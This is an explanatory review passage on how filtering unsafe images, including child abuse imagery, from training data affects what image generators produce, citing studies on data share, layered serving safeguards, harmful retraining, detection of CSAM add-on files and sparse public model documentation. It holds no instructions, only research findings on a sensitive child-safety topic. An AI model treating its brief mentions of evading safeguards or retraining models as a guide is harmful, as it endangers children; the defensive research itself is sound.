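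A controlled experiment suggests that the share of unsafe images in the training data, rather than their number, affects how much unsafe imagery a model produces. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different amounts of unsafe imagery, such as violence and nudity, then prompted it mostly for unsafe images. When 96,000 unsafe images made up 1.2% of a dataset of 7.9 million, 20.6% of the output was unsafe. When the same 96,000 made up 9.6% of a dataset of one million, 26.2% was unsafe. Shrinking the dataset to one million while keeping the share at 1.2% made no significant difference.

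If images of children follow the same pattern as these categories, a filter with a given detection rate should protect a model trained on billions of images about as well as one trained on millions. This is more hopeful than what Creţu and colleagues expect. It is still unproven, because Friedrich and colleagues did not study images of children and tested no more than about eight million images.

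The two studies agree on other points. Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, and 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe. They suspect that the model combines safe parts into unsafe images. Further training on entirely safe images also reduced the benefit of filtering, raising the unsafe share from 16.6% to 25.3% in the model with the cleanest data. They found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but their standard filter removed only 1.2% of the images, so this result is weak evidence about a filter that removes 27%.

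### Filtering alongside other safeguards

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering on its own, but a company that runs a generator as a service can also block requests, check the output and suspend accounts. Filtering may be more useful in that setting than the experiment suggests, because if a user needs more attempts to get a prohibited image, the other safeguards have more chances to catch an attempt. They call for research on combining filtering with other safeguards, but doubt that small barriers will deter highly motivated offenders.

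The closest thing to a reply from Thorn, which recommended separating children from adult content, is a paper by Kale and colleagues, several of whom work there. They do not dispute the results. They list partial data cleaning as an open problem and conclude that the method "may be effective, though the bar is high". They want formal guarantees about what a model can't generate, which no current test provides. They consider it more urgent to make released models resistant to harmful retraining, because most AI-generated abuse material comes from released models.

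Some developers remove sexual content rather than images of children. Runway, which makes video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it keeps sexual content involving adults or minors out of its training data and tests its models before release as far as the law allows. This approach avoids wrongly removing images of playgrounds and young mothers, but it depends on recognising sexual content reliably. Thorn warns that general filters for adult content may miss signals specific to abuse material.

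Filtering doesn't stop people from retraining a model after its release, and other researchers are working on this gap. People often share the retrained result as a small add-on file, and the websites that host these files need a way to check them without generating anything illegal. Suriyakumar and colleagues measured how an add-on changes a model's internal activity, and tested their method on real CSAM add-ons with the help of organisations authorised to hold them. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines only the numbers in the file. In a test with harmless add-ons, its classifier scored 0.993 at separating those trained on faces of children, youths and adults, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such screening can stop a harmful add-on from spreading through a public website, but it can't check files that people keep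 or exchange privately.

Better filters may not need to find every image of a child. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which images contribute to a model's ability to depict children. If images of distant figures and partly visible bodies contribute little, a detector could be designed to prioritize the images that contribute more, and its detection rate across all images of children would understate its value.

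Outsiders can't easily judge how much any of this protects commercial models. Kale and colleagues looked for public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card or system card, and only those for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported any evaluation concerning children or CSAM. The other developers may have safeguards that they don't describe.
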